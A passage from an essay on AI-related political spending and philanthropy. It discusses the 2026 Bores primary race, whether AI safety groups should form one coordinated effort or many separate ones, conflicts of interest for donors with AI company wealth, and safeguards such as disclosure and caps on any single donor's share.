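Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written a law regulating AI, ran for Congress in Manhattan in 2026. Brown and colleagues reported on 17 June, six days before the Democratic primary, that Leading the Future had spent $7.6 million against him. Groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million for him, and Chris Larsen, an Anthropic investor, had pledged another $3.5 million. These sums total more than $21 million, about twice CAISI's 2026 appropriation.

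Micah Lasher won, as CBS News reported in *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026). Leicht writes that $19 million could not elect Bores. That is well above the figure for Bores's side a week earlier, so it may include late spending or money from the other side. Leicht also describes Lasher as the favourite from the start, so the result is weak evidence of what the money achieved. Leading the Future could take credit for a defeat that might have happened anyway, and Bores's supporters could say they had kept him competitive.

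The effect on other politicians may matter more than the result. Leicht reports that party leaders in Congress have encouraged members not to take a position on AI, and that some candidates avoid the subject because taking either side could attract heavy spending against them. If he is right, donors who wanted politicians to take AI seriously have discouraged some of them from talking about it.

### One strategy or many

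Leicht's remedy is to fund many separate organisations with different politics. He thinks a conservative candidate might listen to a donor who worries about AI, but not if that donor has roots in the Democratic establishment. A left-wing candidate might accept a warning about AI only from a group without ties to AI companies. If a few similar organisations represent AI safety, opponents can also raise money against them as a single target. He thinks this would be harder to do if each political camp had its own AI safety group.

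Leicht adds that nobody yet knows which safety policies are best. If every group backs the same plan, Congress could adopt it in full and still find that it doesn't work. He would rather see safety groups argue in public.

Supporters of one coordinated effort expect Democrats to lead on regulating technology, and argue that no Democrat can build a majority while fighting unions, child safety groups and the industry all at once. They also say a large alliance can decide what it will accept and punish a lawmaker who offers less. Ten small groups might make ten different demands, and a company lobbyist could use one group's demands to argue against another's.

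Public First has tried to broaden its appeal without splitting up. In July its advocacy arm announced a $15 million project to win conservative support for AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*, 2026). This partly answers the complaint about narrowness, but opponents can still trace the project to the same network, so it may do little to reduce the backlash that Leicht describes.

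A coalition trying to pass or block a bill has to agree on its demands, but research organisations are more useful when they disagree, because one may notice what another has missed. Funders could therefore support competing think tanks even if they want a single lobbying campaign. Having separate think tanks won't help much, though, if the same Anthropic shareholders fund them all.

Leicht's plan would also take time. He says new groups need experienced staff with good reputations in Washington, who will not take tactical orders from donors. He accepts that designing politics around donors' tastes looks undemocratic, but argues that the money will come anyway.

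### What donors can influence

Reich calls large-scale philanthropy the use of private assets for public influence, and thinks it becomes more dangerous when donors try to change public policy. Taxpayers also share the cost, since donors can deduct gifts and avoid capital gains tax on donated shares. In his view, donors should pay for experiments and then ask an elected legislature to adopt the successful ones. The focused research organisations that preceded X-Labs roughly followed this path, although the National Science Foundation adopted the idea without a specific vote in Congress.

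Berger sees a large gift as an extension of ordinary giving, in which people act on their own idea of a better world. He argues that philanthropy can help people whom governments and markets neglect, such as children abroad who need a malaria vaccine but cannot vote in American elections. That defence is weaker for US AI policy, where most of the people affected can vote. It still partly applies, because a serious AI accident could also harm foreigners and future generations, who cannot vote.

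Critics of the Horizon fellowships pointed out that a donor rarely needs to give instructions to have influence, and the same applies when a funder chooses which organisations will exist. Coefficient recruits founders to fill gaps that its own staff have identified. If the staff overlook a subject, perhaps because nobody they know works on it, there may be no applicant to correct them. *Reflections on “third wave” philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth* makes a related complaint that the new donors are more likely to know people at organisations like Coefficient than to know experienced community organisers.

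Local people can also reject a project that experts consider sound. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Priya Shanker cites Mark Zuckerberg's $100 million effort to reform schools in Newark, New Jersey, as a warning against making plans without the people they affect. A well-funded AI policy group could make a similar mistake if it left workers or state governments out of its planning.

Dependence on one funder is easier to measure. Muehlhauser says money from other sources is scarcer than Coefficient's, which gives grantees a reason to avoid upsetting Coefficient. Coefficient directed over $1 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). More than $200 million of its 2025 giving involved donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, according to its *Senior Advisor, GCR Partnerships*. But a grantee with three donors who all follow Coefficient's advice still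 depends on Coefficient's judgement. Berger expects new AI donors to defer to organisations like his well under half the time, which would reduce this dependence.

AI wealth brings a more direct conflict of interest. A donor who owns Anthropic shares could lose money if an auditor finds a serious fault in Claude, or gain if a new rule burdens Anthropic's rivals more. TNW adds that a fall in AI shares would cut the budget for scrutinising AI companies just as the case for scrutiny grew stronger. Coefficient is less exposed than the new donors because most of its money so far has come from Facebook. Anthropic executives favour it as a channel for their giving, though Berger told Smith that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation."

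The OpenAI Foundation has the closest tie to an AI company, because its wealth depends on the company it helps to control. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* compares it with the foundations that California created in the 1990s when non-profit health insurers became for-profit companies. Those foundations had boards separate from the companies their money came from. An auditor that took OpenAI Foundation money to examine OpenAI's models would find it harder to persuade people that it was independent.

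### Safeguards and how well they work

Disclosure is the most common protection. It lets readers judge a claim with the funder in mind. Coefficient lists its grants publicly, which is how outsiders know what Redwood received, and Asterisk states that it keeps full control over what it publishes. But disclosure fails when money passes through an intermediary that doesn't have to name the donor, as some of Horizon's funding did.

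Some organisations also limit what donors can do. Most of the Institute for Progress's money is not tied to particular projects, so a funder cannot easily dictate its next paper. TechCongress and Horizon refuse corporate money. These rules prevent some obvious abuses, but a funder can still decline to renew an unrestricted grant, and a ban on corporate money does not stop employees from donating their company shares.

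There is little evidence about how well any of this works. Grantees do sometimes disagree with their funders' friends. Asterisk let Reich criticise large-scale philanthropy alongside the head of its own funder, and a fellow at the Institute for Progress publicly doubted X-Labs. These examples are encouraging, but they don't show whether fear of losing a grant stopped people from writing other reports. A better check would be to ask former staff, in confidence, whether concern about a donor ever changed what they published.

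A limit on each donor's share is probably the strongest protection, because an organisation that could survive losing any one donor can risk annoying it. TechCongress accepts no more than 25 per cent of its budget from a single source. A new group whose founder Coefficient recruited would find that limit almost impossible to meet in its first year, so its funders would have to agree in advance on a date by which other donors will supply most of the money.
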